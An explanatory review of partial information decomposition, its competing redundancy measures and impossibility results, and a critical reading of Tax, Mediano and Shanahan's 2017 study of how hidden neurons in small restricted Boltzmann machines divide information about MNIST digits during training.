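# Partial information decomposition of generative neural networks: the 2017 study by Tax, Mediano and Shanahan

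## How information is split into redundant, unique and synergistic parts

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a mathematical method for working out how several variables share the information they carry about another variable. In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) applied it to a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple two-layer neural network, while the network learned to recognise handwritten digits. They wanted to know whether the neurons in its hidden layer all carry the same information about the digit or come to specialise, and when in training any specialisation occurs.

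The journal *Entropy* published the paper in September 2017, in a special issue on information decomposition that grew out of an informal workshop in Frankfurt in December 2016. Lizier, Bertschinger and colleagues (2018) recall in *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions* that the participants debated which of the method's axioms might have to be dropped. Tax and colleagues therefore took up PID when its users broadly accepted the framework but disagreed about how to calculate its central quantity. That disagreement continues, and it affects how far one can trust the study's use of the word "specialise".

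### From mutual information to four parts

Take one neuron and one label. The label Y is the target and the neuron Z is a source. Mutual information is the average amount, in bits, by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; Z) = Σ p(y, z) log₂ ( p(y, z) / ( p(y) p(z) ) )

The sum runs over all values of both variables. The result is zero when the two are independent, and it cannot exceed 1 bit for a neuron that is only ever on or off. Because it is an average, it hides which labels the information concerns. A neuron that responds only to sevens and a neuron that responds only to twos can have exactly the same mutual information with the label. Specific information keeps the labels apart:

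I(Y = y; Z) = Σ p(z | y) log₂ ( p(y | z) / p(y) )

Here the sum runs over the values of Z alone. The quantity measures how far an observation of Z raises the probability of label y, averaged over the occasions when y is the true label. Weight it by p(y), add up over the labels, and the mutual information comes back. (The terminology is a small trap. As Tax and colleagues point out, the researchers who first studied this quantity called it "specific surprise" and used "specific information" for something else.)

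Now add another neuron. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed that the information two sources carry about a target has four parts: redundant information R, which each source provides by itself; unique information U1 and U2, which one source provides and the other does not; and synergistic information S, which is available only from both together. These parts have to fit three mutual informations that ordinary theory already supplies:

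I(Y; Z1) = R + U1

I(Y; Z2) = R + U2

I(Y; Z1, Z2) = R + U1 + U2 + S

That makes three equations with four unknowns. Adding the two single-source equations and subtracting the joint one leaves R − S. The data therefore determine the difference between redundancy and synergy but not the amount of each, so a pair of neurons with a lot of both can look the same as a pair with neither. Before 2010, researchers often used this difference alone, under the name interaction information, and were puzzled that its sign could change. Williams and Beer explained that the sign varies because the quantity combines redundancy and synergy, which can be present at the same time.

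Somebody has to supply the missing equation, and Williams and Beer did so by defining redundancy directly. Their measure, I_min, is

R = Σ p(y) min( I(Y = y; Z1), I(Y = y; Z2) )

Redundant information is the smaller of the two sources' specific information about each label, averaged over the labels. It is never negative and never larger than the information in either source. The unique information in each source and the synergistic information then follow by subtraction.

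### Small cases, in bits

The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or (XOR), where the target is 1 if exactly one of two independent fair bits is 1. Knowing only one input leaves the target equally likely to be 0 or 1, so each input's specific information is zero for both outcomes and the redundancy R is 0. The two inputs together determine the target, so the one bit of information they provide about it is entirely synergistic.

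For an OR gate with independent uniform inputs, the target is 0 a quarter of the time. In that case both inputs are 0, and seeing either one doubles the probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/2, so each input carries 1 bit. When the target is 1, each input carries only 0.082 bits on average, because an input of 0 makes the right answer less likely. The overall average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.082 = 0.311 bits for each input. The two inputs are interchangeable, so all of this information is redundant and none is unique. The joint information is 0.811 bits, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Tax and colleagues use this gate to warn against inferring redundancy from the correlation between neurons, since the inputs are uncorrelated but the redundancy is not zero.

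For an example closer to a network, suppose there are four equally likely labels, a, b, c and d, and a neuron that switches on only for a. Its specific information about a is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its specific information about each of the other labels is log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits, because "off" rules out one of the four labels. The mutual information is 0.811 bits. If a second neuron also detects a, all 0.811 bits are redundant.

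If the other neuron detects b instead, the smaller value under I_min is 0.415 bits for every label, so R = 0.415. Each neuron then has 0.811 − 0.415 = 0.396 bits of unique information. Together the two neurons distinguish a, b and "c or d", which gives 1.5 bits, of which 0.292 are synergy. The synergy comes entirely from c and d, because when both neurons are off, they rule out two labels, while either one alone rules out only one.

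| Case | Redundant | Unique, each source | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.811 |
| Both neurons detect a | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 0.811 |
| One detects a, the other b | 0.415 | 0.396 | 0.292 | 1.5 |
| Two-bit copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

### The same information, or only the same amount?

The last row, the two-bit copy, exposed a problem with I_min. The sources are two independent fair bits and the target is the pair of them. I_min returns 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, whereas most people's first answer is that each source contributes its own bit. I_min gives this result because each source carries exactly 1 bit of specific information about each of the four outcomes, so the minimum is always 1. Harder, Salge and Polani (2012), in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, varied the correlation between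 the inputs and found that I_min stays at 1 bit whether the inputs are identical, independent or anything in between. They argued that I_min compares amounts of information and ignores their content. They proposed the identity property, which requires that when the target is a copy of two sources, the redundancy equals the mutual information between those sources, and so is zero if they are independent.

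It is debatable whether the shared information in the two-bit copy should be zero. Suppose the two bits are a pair of neurons that encode our four labels, with one neuron on for a and b and the other on for a and c. If the label is a, the first neuron excludes c and d and the second excludes b and d, so both exclude d. That common exclusion can reasonably be counted as shared information, and one later measure does so, at log₂ (4/3) = 0.415 bits. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, cite this argument as a reason not to require the identity property of every measure. The argument does not justify counting a full bit as shared. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *On extractable shared information*, allow that independent variables might share some information about their copy, but report that 1 bit is generally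 considered too much.

For the 2017 study the objection can be put precisely. Add U1 and U2 and substitute the definition of I_min, and the total unique information of a pair becomes

U1 + U2 = Σ p(y) | I(Y = y; Z1) − I(Y = y; Z2) |

The two neurons' unique information adds up to the average over labels of the absolute difference in their specific information. For the neurons that detect a and b, the difference is 1.585 bits on two of the four labels and zero on the rest, which gives 0.792, or twice 0.396. Under I_min, "unique" therefore means that two neurons carry unequal amounts of information about the same digit. Two neurons that sort the digits in quite different ways have no unique information if they carry equal amounts about each digit. If one neuron of a pair carries nothing about the label, everything the other carries counts as unique, even if the informative neuron has learned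 nothing new. Any reasonable measure would give this last result, so unique information can rise because one neuron has become less informative.

I_min errs towards too much redundancy, at least relative to one rival measure. Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013) proved in *Quantifying unique information* that I_min never falls below their own measure of shared information. By the three equations, an extra x bits of redundancy adds x bits of synergy and removes x bits from each unique part, so I_min never gives more unique information than their measure does. They consider every joint distribution that preserves each source's own relation to the target. In the a-and-b example, the label fixes both neurons, so only one such distribution exists, and the split is 0.123 bits redundant, 0.689 bits unique to each neuron and no synergy. The gap can therefore be large, since total unique information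 here is 1.377 bits by their measure and 0.792 bits by I_min.

If Tax and colleagues find a lot of unique information with I_min, switching to this rival measure would not remove it. Findings of high redundancy or high synergy depend more on the choice of measure. Tax and colleagues state that for pairs of neurons they obtained "qualitatively identical results" with the Bertschinger measure and with a newer one by Robin Ince. That is reassuring, but they report it in only half a sentence and show no curves for it.

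Tax, Mediano and Shanahan used I_min "despite the known flaws" because of its "extensibility, tractability and inclusion-exclusion properties". I_min works for any number of sources, while the Bertschinger measure handles only two. It can be calculated directly from a table of probabilities, without the numerical optimisation that the Bertschinger measure requires and that Lizier and colleagues describe as difficult in practice. With I_min, one can also compute the overall synergy of a large group of neurons without first computing every other part.

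### Why nobody has found the right measure

Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that, with three or more sources, no definition can keep the virtues of I_min and also satisfy the identity property. They required the identity property, non-negative parts, and the axioms that Williams and Beer had set for any redundancy measure: the order of the sources does not matter, the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target, and adding a source never increases redundancy.

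The proof uses three sources, two independent fair bits and their XOR, and the target is all three together. Any two sources determine the third, so the target holds 2 bits of information and is a relabelled copy of any two sources. Any two sources are also independent, so by the identity property they share no information about the target, which means that all three share none either.

With three sources, however, the decomposition has more kinds of parts, such as the information available either from source 1 alone or from sources 2 and 3 together. Here that part is 1 bit, because sources 2 and 3 together determine source 1. The corresponding parts for sources 2 and 3 are also 1 bit each. These three parts add up to 3 bits, but the total is only 2 bits, so some other part must be −1 bit or lower, which the axioms forbid.

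I_min escapes the contradiction by violating the identity property. This violation is its best-known flaw, but in a sense it is also what keeps the parts non-negative in groups of any size. Matthias and colleagues have since shown that the conflict arises from weaker assumptions than those Rauh and colleagues used. Their proof requires the identity property only for independent sources and does not need the axiom about adding sources. It does need the previously unstated assumption that relabelling the outcomes changes nothing. With only two sources the conflict disappears, and the Bertschinger measure satisfies every requirement. Most of the 2017 analysis uses pairs, so the theorem applies only to its larger groups.

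For pairs of sources, Matthias and colleagues proved in their main theorem, first posted in December 2025, that the redundant, unique and synergistic parts can inherit any two of three desirable properties of mutual information, but not all three. The properties are being non-negative, being unchanged by relabelling, and obeying the chain rule, by which the information about a two-part target equals the information about one part plus the information about the other given the first.

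Their example has two independent fair bits as sources, and its target is the pair made up of source 1 and the XOR of both sources. If source 1 is the first part of the target, the redundancy is 0, because source 2 carries no information about source 1, and source 1 can add nothing about the XOR once its own value is known. If the XOR comes first, neither source alone carries information about it, but once it is known, each source determines the other, so both fully determine source 1 and share 1 bit. The redundancy is therefore 0 or 1 bit, depending on the order of the target's parts. I_min does not satisfy the chain rule. This seems to matter little for Tax and colleagues, because their target is a single label with no natural components, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to split "which digit" into "odd or even" and "which one of those".

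Some researchers have concluded that the framework itself is flawed. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026), in *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition*, construct two systems whose corresponding parts are all equal, although the sources carry different total information about the target. If so, no rule can recover the total from the parts, whatever axioms one picks. For the XOR triple, they suggest treating the three one-bit parts as linked and leaving one out of the sum, which gives the correct 2 bits. Matthias and colleagues object to such repairs, arguing that the parts should not be called redundant and unique information if they no longer add up to what a source carries.

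Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, reject the subtraction that produces three of the four parts. They define each part as the information gained in moving from one state of knowledge to another, so a source's unique information depends on whether it is observed before or after the other source. Their approach is coherent, but it does not give the single value for unique information that the 2017 paper plots.

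Mediano co-wrote the fullest survey of the dispute, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*. In it, Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best. They check 19 measures against 21 properties, of which I_min satisfies 13 and the Bertschinger measure 16, the highest score. They do not name a best measure, and advise researchers to choose one by purpose. Researchers who interpret the parts as amounts of information that can be transmitted or used need them to be non-negative, while those who can make sense of misinformation may accept negative values.

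Their table also supports Tax and colleagues' choice of I_min. Only three of the 19 measures keep every part non-negative with three or more sources. One is I_min, another was designed for Gaussian variables, and the third appeared after 2017. Tax and colleagues therefore had few alternatives that year if they wanted to decompose the information in groups of on-off neurons without negative parts.

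## The 2017 experiment: what changed during training

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) has two layers of on-off units. Each unit connects to every unit in the other layer and to none in its own. The visible layer holds the data and the hidden layer learns patterns in them. Tax and colleagues used a variant known as a discriminative RBM, whose visible layer also holds the class label, so the image x of a digit and its label y both connect to the hidden neurons h. The network assigns an energy to every combination of the three:

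E(y, x, h) = −hᵀWx − bᵀx − cᵀh − hᵀUy − dᵀy

Here y is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the right digit and 0 elsewhere. W holds the weights between hidden neurons and pixels, and U the weights between hidden neurons and labels. The biases b, c and d set how readily each pixel, hidden neuron and label switches on by itself. The probability of a combination is proportional to e^(−E), so lower-energy combinations are more likely.

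Since hidden neurons have no connections to one another, they are independent once the visible layer is fixed. Each switches on with probability

p(Hj = 1 | y, x) = σ(cj + Ujy + Σ Wji xi)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A hidden neuron's state is therefore a weighted coin toss, and the same image can switch it on in one trial and leave it off in the next.

Training adjusts the weights to make each image and its label more probable. The exact adjustment requires an average over every state the network could produce, which would take too long to compute. Tax and colleagues approximated it with contrastive divergence, which starts from a training example, samples back and forth between the layers for a few steps, and then makes the example more probable and the resulting sample less probable. This objective trains the network to model the whole image as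 well as the label, which is why the paper's title calls the models generative even though their name includes the word "discriminative".

### Networks, images and samples

The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Tax and colleagues redrew each image every time they showed it to a network, turning each pixel on with a probability equal to its brightness. They trained 100 networks, each with 20 hidden neurons and its own random seed, at a fixed learning rate of 0.01, and saved snapshots during training. Their learning curves cover about 60,000 training examples, roughly one pass through MNIST's training set. The networks ended with an error rate of about 20%, which is poor for this task. Tax and colleagues had kept them small to see the changes more clearly, and had made little effort to tune the training.

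To estimate the probabilities at each snapshot, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan sampled the network's state many times. A full decomposition over 20 neurons was infeasible, so they drew pairs of neurons, split each pair's information about the digit into its parts, and averaged over the pairs. Small samples make unrelated variables look slightly related. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the data for each pair separately, which destroys any real relationship, and subtracted the average value that the shuffled data gave.

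The formula for a hidden neuron includes the label, but Tax, Mediano and Shanahan do not say whether they supplied the true label, a predicted one or none when they sampled the hidden layer. If they supplied the true label, a neuron could carry information about the digit that came through the label weights U rather than from the image.

### Two phases

The average entropy of a hidden neuron, which measures how unpredictable its state is, rose quickly and settled at 0.8 to 0.9 bits. A neuron with that entropy spends about a quarter to a third of the time in its less common state, whether on or off. Tax and colleagues took the high value to mean that the neurons were using most of their capacity. High entropy alone does not show this, because a neuron that was on or off at random with equal probability, regardless of its input, would have the maximum entropy of 1 bit.

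Pairwise neuron information, the average mutual information between two hidden neurons, rose rapidly, peaked partway through training and fell back to near zero, which means that pairs of neurons first became correlated and then almost independent.

Single-neuron information, the mutual information between one hidden neuron and the digit, also rose at first, and it rose similarly in all the neurons. The neurons then split into two groups: about half continued to gain information about the digit, while the other half lost most of what they had. The split was not visible in the network's error rate, which fell steadily throughout training.

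In pairs of neurons, redundant information was the largest part of the decomposition early on, but unique information later overtook it. Synergy and the pair's total information rose throughout training. Tax and colleagues concluded that neurons first learn the same things about the digit and then specialise.

These changes happened in sequence. Redundancy began to decline when pairwise neuron information peaked, the split in single-neuron information came next, and unique information overtook redundancy last. Tax and colleagues report the same order in networks of several sizes, with the events closer together in the larger ones, but they do not show those results.

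Tax and colleagues admit that they have no solid explanation for the split. They suggest that training may get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves, or that some neurons may lose information of their own and contribute through synergy instead. PID makes the second suggestion testable. If a neuron carries no information about the digit by itself, its redundant and unique parts are both zero, so anything it adds to a partner must be synergy. The average synergy did rise, as this explanation requires, but they do not report whether it was higher in pairs that included a neuron from the low group.

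The training objective suggests another possible explanation, which they do not discuss. Training rewards the network for modelling 784 pixels as well as the single label. A neuron that began to represent the slant or thickness of a stroke could therefore lose information about the digit and still make the network a better model of the images. Measuring each neuron's information about the image would help distinguish this explanation from the other two.

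### Did the neurons specialise?

Subtract one single-source PID equation from the other, and the redundancy cancels:

I(Y; Z1) − I(Y; Z2) = U1 − U2

Neither unique part can be negative, so their sum is at least as large as the difference between the amounts of information the two neurons carry on their own. The split created such a difference in many pairs, so it would have raised the average unique information regardless of what the informative neurons had learned.

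An extreme case shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that all 20 neurons start as exact copies of one another, so all their information about the digit is redundant. Ten of them then turn into pure noise while the other ten stay the same. Of the 190 possible pairs, 45 contain two copies, whose information is all redundant, 100 contain a copy and a noise neuron, whose information is all unique, and 45 contain only noise. Averaged over all pairs, unique information now makes up 100/145, or 69%, of the total, so the network has gone from a redundant phase to a unique phase although no neuron has gained any information about the digit.

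In the real networks, the neurons that stayed informative were not copies of one another. Tax and colleagues found that the average information shared by a pair of neurons fell to near zero. In the imaginary network, that average would be about 0.2 bits, because two copies would share their entire entropy.

Pairwise neuron information also limits redundancy directly. The three PID equations give

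R − S = I(Z1; Z2) − I(Z1; Z2 | Y)

The last term is the information that the two neurons carry about each other when the digit is known. It is never negative, so redundancy can exceed synergy by at most the pairwise neuron information. When the pairwise neuron information fell to near zero, average redundancy could no longer be much higher than average synergy.

Tax and colleagues present the peak, the split and the change from redundant to unique information as "three complementary pieces of evidence" for two phases. They note that single-neuron information is an upper limit on a neuron's unique information, and that correlated neurons usually have more redundancy. In fact, the first two findings account for much of the third. Tax and colleagues report averages over all pairs, but a better test of specialisation would decompose only pairs in which both neurons belonged to the informative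 half.

The same algebra limits how much the objection to I_min could change these results. If another measure gives less redundancy for a pair, it must also give less synergy by the same amount, and more unique information. If its parts cannot be negative, its redundancy can be lower than that of I_min by no more than the I_min synergy. Early in training, when synergy was still low, switching measures could therefore reduce redundancy only a little. Later the reduction could be larger, but that would make the unique phase more pronounced. This makes Tax, Mediano and Shanahan's report that the Bertschinger measure gave the same pattern more credible. The argument does not apply to Ince's measure, whose parts can be negative.

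The two phases are therefore probably real features of these networks, and the neurons did become less alike. Tax and colleagues go further and suggest that "disentangled representations" emerge at the transition. They define these as representations whose parts correspond consistently to the separate factors that produced the data, such as the slant of a digit. But they measured only information about the label, so their results cannot show whether any neuron corresponds to such a factor.

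### The comparison with deep networks

Tax and colleagues describe their findings as in line with Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's much-debated 2017 study of how deep networks learn, *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. That study builds on the information bottleneck, the idea that a good internal representation keeps what is needed to predict the label and discards the rest of the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby treated each hidden layer T as a single variable and tracked how much information it carried about the input, I(X; T), and about the label, I(T; Y).

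Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main networks had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons and learned a yes-or-no rule over 4,096 possible inputs. To calculate the information, they sorted the neurons' outputs, which varied continuously between −1 and 1, into 30 bins. Over 50 random starts, they found a short fitting phase, in which the layers gained information about the label, and then a long compression phase, in which the layers lost information about the input. The change came at about 350 epochs (passes through the training data), when the adjustments to the weights went from a steady drift to something like random diffusion. They argued that compression is largely why deep networks still do well on examples they were not trained on.

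The RBM results only weakly resemble Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's. Compression is a change in how much a whole layer retains of its input, while the move from redundant to unique information is a change in how pairs of neurons divide what they carry about the label, and either could happen without the other. The timing also differs, since Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's second phase begins once the training error is already small, whereas both of the RBM's phases took place within about one pass through the data, while the error was still falling fast. Tax and colleagues looked at the slow final stretch of training, where compression would be expected, and saw nothing unusual. They did not analyse the drift and diffusion of the weights.

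Tax, Mediano and Shanahan also disagree with Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby about whether single neurons are worth examining. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby wrote that because very many networks perform equally well, attempts to interpret single neurons "can be meaningless". They chose whole layers because a layer's total information stays the same under any reversible rearrangement of its neurons' activity. Such a rearrangement does change the redundant, unique and synergistic parts of that information, which PID of neurons measures and whole-layer analysis does not.

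In *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) examined the theory's three central claims: that training has two distinct phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that diffusion causes compression. They concluded that none of them holds in general. Networks whose neurons have no upper limit on their output did well without a compression phase. In an updated version of the paper, Saxe and colleagues reproduced compression with full-batch training, which uses all the data at every step and so removes the randomness that was supposed to cause compression. They also found that networks discard irrelevant parts of the input while fitting the labels, not in a later phase.

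The measurement itself has a more basic problem. In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out that a network with smooth, strictly increasing neurons and no randomness almost always produces different activity for different inputs, even if the difference is tiny. The true I(X; T) is then infinite for continuous inputs and equal to the entropy of the input for discrete ones, so it cannot fall during training. The apparent compression came from the binning, and it disappeared as Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins smaller. The binned values had tracked clustering, the tendency of inputs from the same class to produce similar activity.

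Goldfeld and colleagues then added random noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and measurement, which made the information finite and dependent on the weights. Compression occurred in some of these networks. One of them reached 97% accuracy on test data. When the researchers changed its training to keep the neurons away from their limits, compression almost disappeared and accuracy was 98%, so compression was not needed for good generalisation.

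The RBM avoids this problem because its hidden neurons are random by design. An image sets only the probability that a neuron is on, so the randomness hides tiny differences between images. Each neuron has two states and can carry at most 1 bit, so researchers can estimate its information by counting, without choosing bins. Training uses the same random states. The quantities that Tax and colleagues measured are therefore well defined, whether or not the theory they compared them with is correct.

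That theory is still in dispute. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, used improved estimates and found compression even in networks whose neurons do not saturate. The amount varied greatly between random initialisations, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Shwartz-Ziv himself found no compression phase in later work with Alemi on infinitely wide networks. A review, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), describes the evidence as inconsistent. The most recent attempt to repair the theory, *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025), accepts that the original compression was not a genuine information-theoretic effect and adds synergy between inputs. This brings the bottleneck approach closer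 to PID, although Tax and colleagues measured synergy between hidden neurons rather than inputs.

### Other networks that develop

Few researchers have followed PID through the training of other artificial networks. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) did so in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, using networks whose neurons can take only a few values. This choice also avoids the problem that Goldfeld and colleagues identified. They calculated how many neurons one must observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. This number fell during training on both MNIST and a set of small colour photographs.

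This result may differ from the rising synergy in the RBMs because the two studies used different measures. Tax and colleagues measured the amount of synergy in a pair of neurons, which can grow simply because the pair's total information grows, while Ehrlich and colleagues averaged over all the information in a layer. Ehrlich and colleagues also cite Yu and colleagues (2020), who used PID to analyse the filters of convolutional networks, which are small pattern detectors that are each applied across a whole image. A filter produces a map of responses rather than a single on-off state, so its results are hard to compare with the split among the RBM's neurons.

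Living neurons developed in the opposite order in a paper from the same special issue, *Quantifying Information Modification in Developing Neural Networks via Partial Information Decomposition* (Wibral, Finn and colleagues, 2017). The researchers analysed recordings made over five weeks from a culture of about 50,000 rat cortical neurons, applying the Bertschinger measure to 240 pairs of electrode signals. The target was whether one signal would show activity in the next 8 milliseconds, and the two sources were the recent pasts of that signal and the other signal in the pair.

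In the first two weeks, most of the information was unique to a signal's own past, but there was very little of it, typically less than a thousandth of a bit. Most of it was then synergistic or shared, and in the last two weeks shared information dominated. By that time, bursts of activity were spreading through the whole culture. Wibral and colleagues counted none in the recordings from the first two weeks, then 7, 50 and 73 in the later ones. When all the neurons fire together, the past of any one of them predicts much the same thing as the past of any other. The choice of measure probably does not explain the contrast with the RBMs, since earlier work with I_min, which Lizier and colleagues summarise, also found that redundancy and synergy generally increase as cultures develop.

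The two experiments used different targets. In the culture, the target was the network's own future activity, and there was no task or outside input, which Wibral and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for the late redundancy. The RBMs received a new image at every step and were trained to tell images apart. Wibral and colleagues also warn that PID describes a mechanism together with its inputs. For example, an XOR gate is purely synergistic when both inputs vary at random, but if one input is fixed, all the information is unique to the other. Similarly, the two phases were found in these RBMs on MNIST, and the same networks could divide their information differently on other images.

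## Larger networks and larger groups of neurons

Tax and colleagues also trained RBMs with 20 to 500 hidden neurons until the networks stopped improving. To save computation, they analysed these networks only at the end of training. The error rate in classifying digits fell from about 20% with 20 hidden neurons to about 5% with 500, but each neuron carried less information about the digit in larger networks. Tax and colleagues concluded that larger networks have less efficient neurons and more distributed representations, in which many neurons each hold a little of the information.

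The information each neuron carries about the digit need not fall as the network grows. The digit has at most 3.32 bits of entropy, but neurons can carry the same information, so each of 500 neurons could carry as much as the best of 20. The fall is therefore a finding about training. Calling the larger networks "less efficient" is harder to justify, because these networks also learn to model the pixels, and one with 500 hidden neurons can represent details of handwriting unrelated to the digit.

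Unique information behaved in a way that Tax and colleagues call "somewhat counterintuitive". In larger networks it was smaller in bits but made up a larger share of a pair's total information. The PID equations show how both can happen:

U1 + U2 = I(Y; Z1) + I(Y; Z2) − 2R

If redundancy shrinks faster than the information each neuron carries, the share of unique information can rise while its amount falls. For example, if each neuron of a pair carries 0.30 bits, of which 0.15 are redundant, and the pair has 0.10 bits of synergy, the unique information is 0.30 bits out of a total of 0.55, or 55%. In a larger network, each neuron might carry 0.10 bits, of which 0.02 are redundant, and the pair might have 0.04 bits of synergy. The unique information falls to 0.16 bits but makes up 73% of the total. Tax and colleagues attribute the change to weaker correlations between neurons in larger networks.

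This makes it unclear which networks have more specialised neurons. One of the paper's main results is that single neurons are less specialised in larger networks, because each carries fewer bits about the digit. In its analysis of training, however, the paper treats a shift from redundant to unique information as the sign of specialisation. By that standard, neurons in the larger networks are more specialised.

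### The synergy of a group

Pairs cannot reveal information that requires three or more neurons. Tax, Mediano and Shanahan therefore sampled groups of K neurons, with K equal to 2, 5, 10 or 12, and calculated the synergy of each group:

S = I(Y; Z1, …, ZK) − Σ p(y) maxᵢ I(Y = y; all sources except Zᵢ)

For each digit, the second term uses the most informative set of K − 1 neurons, so the group's synergy is the information lost by removing the neuron that matters least for each digit, averaged over the digits. For two neurons, the formula gives the same synergy as I_min.

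Under this definition, a group has zero synergy if even one of its neurons adds nothing, however much the others depend on one another. If 10 neurons in a 20-neuron network added nothing to any group, every group of 12 would contain at least two of them and so have zero synergy.

To compare networks, Tax and colleagues divided each group's synergy by the group's total information about the digit. As the group size K increased, normalised synergy peaked in larger networks. They suggest that large networks may succeed partly by making better use of relationships among many neurons.

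But this kind of synergy can also arise when neurons simply make independent errors. Suppose the target is a fair coin and every neuron reports it with the same accuracy. Removing any neuron then costs the same amount, so the group's synergy is just the information gained by adding the last neuron. As a share of the group's total, it is:

| Accuracy of each neuron | Two neurons | Five neurons |
|---|---|---|
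| 90% | 28% | 4% |
| 60% | 49% | 19% |

Making the neurons less accurate raises the share by a factor of 1.7 for groups of two and 5 for groups of five. Neurons in larger networks carry less information about the digit, so this effect alone could make the share higher in larger networks than in smaller ones, with a gap that widens as K grows. The correction for small samples would not remove this effect, because shuffling the data also destroys each neuron's own relationship with the digit. A comparison with groups of neurons that make independent errors would show how much of the pattern needs another explanation.

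The table's values for different K are not directly comparable. In the trained RBMs, normalised synergy was roughly a fifth for pairs, a few hundredths for groups of five and about a hundredth for groups of ten or twelve, but larger groups do not necessarily have less synergy overall. The figure for twelve neurons includes only information that requires all twelve, not what smaller sets within the group provide together. The total in the denominator also grows with K. Estimation gets harder too, because the number of possible combinations of neuron states and the ten digits rises from 40 for two on-off neurons to 40,960 for twelve.

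### Too many terms

A full decomposition would include the synergy of those smaller sets, but the number of terms grows very fast. Each term represents information available from certain groups of sources and from no others, and information available from a group remains available when another source is added to it. Two sources give 4 terms, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give over 7.8 million. Ordinary mutual information provides only one equation for each group of sources, so five sources give 31 equations for 7,579 unknowns.

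When the 2017 study was published, nobody had computed the number of terms for nine sources. In 2023, Christian Jäkel and a team led by Lennart Van Hirtum independently found that there are about 2.9 × 10⁴¹. Calculating all of these terms is still infeasible.

### Do small networks disentangle?

The abstract of the 2017 paper states that neurons in smaller networks learn more specific information "about certain features of the input", which suggests that having few neurons can encourage disentangled representations. This claim, too, goes beyond the label information the experiment measured. To check it, Tax and colleagues would have needed data on factors such as slant, which MNIST does not record.

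A network whose neurons carry more information about the label on average could even be less disentangled. In a hypothetical network where ten neurons each detect one digit and the rest record features unrelated to the digit, each detector carries 0.469 bits about the label. The average is 0.23 bits per neuron if the network has 20 neurons in total, and 0.009 bits if it has 500. The average falls 25-fold, although both networks separate the digit completely from everything else. But a small network may have to mix several features in each neuron because it has too few neurons to separate them.

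Tax, Mediano and Shanahan proposed extending their analysis to variational autoencoders. These networks compress an image into a few random quantities, called latent variables, and learn to reconstruct the image from them. In *Non-Synergistic Variational Autoencoders* (2019), Barrientos and Sootla penalised synergy between latent variables during training to encourage disentanglement. *Disentangled Representations via Synergy Minimization* (2017) had already proposed minimising synergy for the same purpose. If low synergy is a sign of disentanglement, the RBMs do not fit this pattern well, since their synergy kept rising through the period when Tax and colleagues thought disentangled representations emerged.

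Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, made the measurement that the RBM experiment lacked. They used two collections of artificial images whose generating factors are known. dSprites contains 737,280 images that vary in shape, size, rotation and horizontal and vertical position. 3DShapes contains 480,000 images that vary in six factors, including the colours of the floor, wall and object. Tokui and Sato trained four kinds of autoencoder with six latent variables each. They took one factor at a time as the target, one latent variable as the first source and the other five together as the second.

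In a disentangled representation, one latent variable should hold all the information about a factor, and that information should be unique to it. Tokui and Sato calculated upper and lower limits for each part of the decomposition. These limits hold under any measure with non-negative parts, so they did not have to choose between the competing definitions. For example, the unique information in one latent variable is at least the information it holds about the factor minus the information all the other variables hold together.

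Tokui and Sato found that autoencoders with similar disentanglement scores had different mixtures of redundancy and synergy. One type, β-TCVAE, separated position and size in dSprites but encoded rotation synergistically. Another, FactorVAE, had little redundancy between individual latent variables but a lot between one variable and all the others together. Tax and colleagues sampled pairs of neurons in their RBMs, and low redundancy between two neurons likewise does not rule out redundancy with a larger group. Tokui and Sato analysed autoencoders that were already trained, so they did not test whether these networks also move from redundant to unique information as they learn.

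### Analysing a whole layer

Ehrlich and colleagues criticise sampling a few neurons from a layer, and cite the 2017 study as an example. Sampling can underestimate synergy because it misses any information that requires more neurons than the sample contains. For example, if the label depends on whether an odd number of three random on-off neurons are on, every pair appears to carry no information about the label.

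A sample can also overestimate synergy, because information that requires two neurons within the sample may be available from a single neuron outside it. For example, by I_min, 15% of the information in any two of the ten digit detectors described above is synergistic, for the same reason as in the pair that detects a and b. But in the full set of ten, the detector for the correct digit is enough to identify it, so no information requires two neurons. Much of the roughly 20% synergy in pairs from the trained RBMs could have arisen in the same way.

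Ehrlich and colleagues avoided sampling by building networks with layers small enough to decompose completely. The average number of neurons needed for a piece of information, which they call representational complexity, is

C = Σ m(α) Π(α) / I(Y; Z1, …, Zn)

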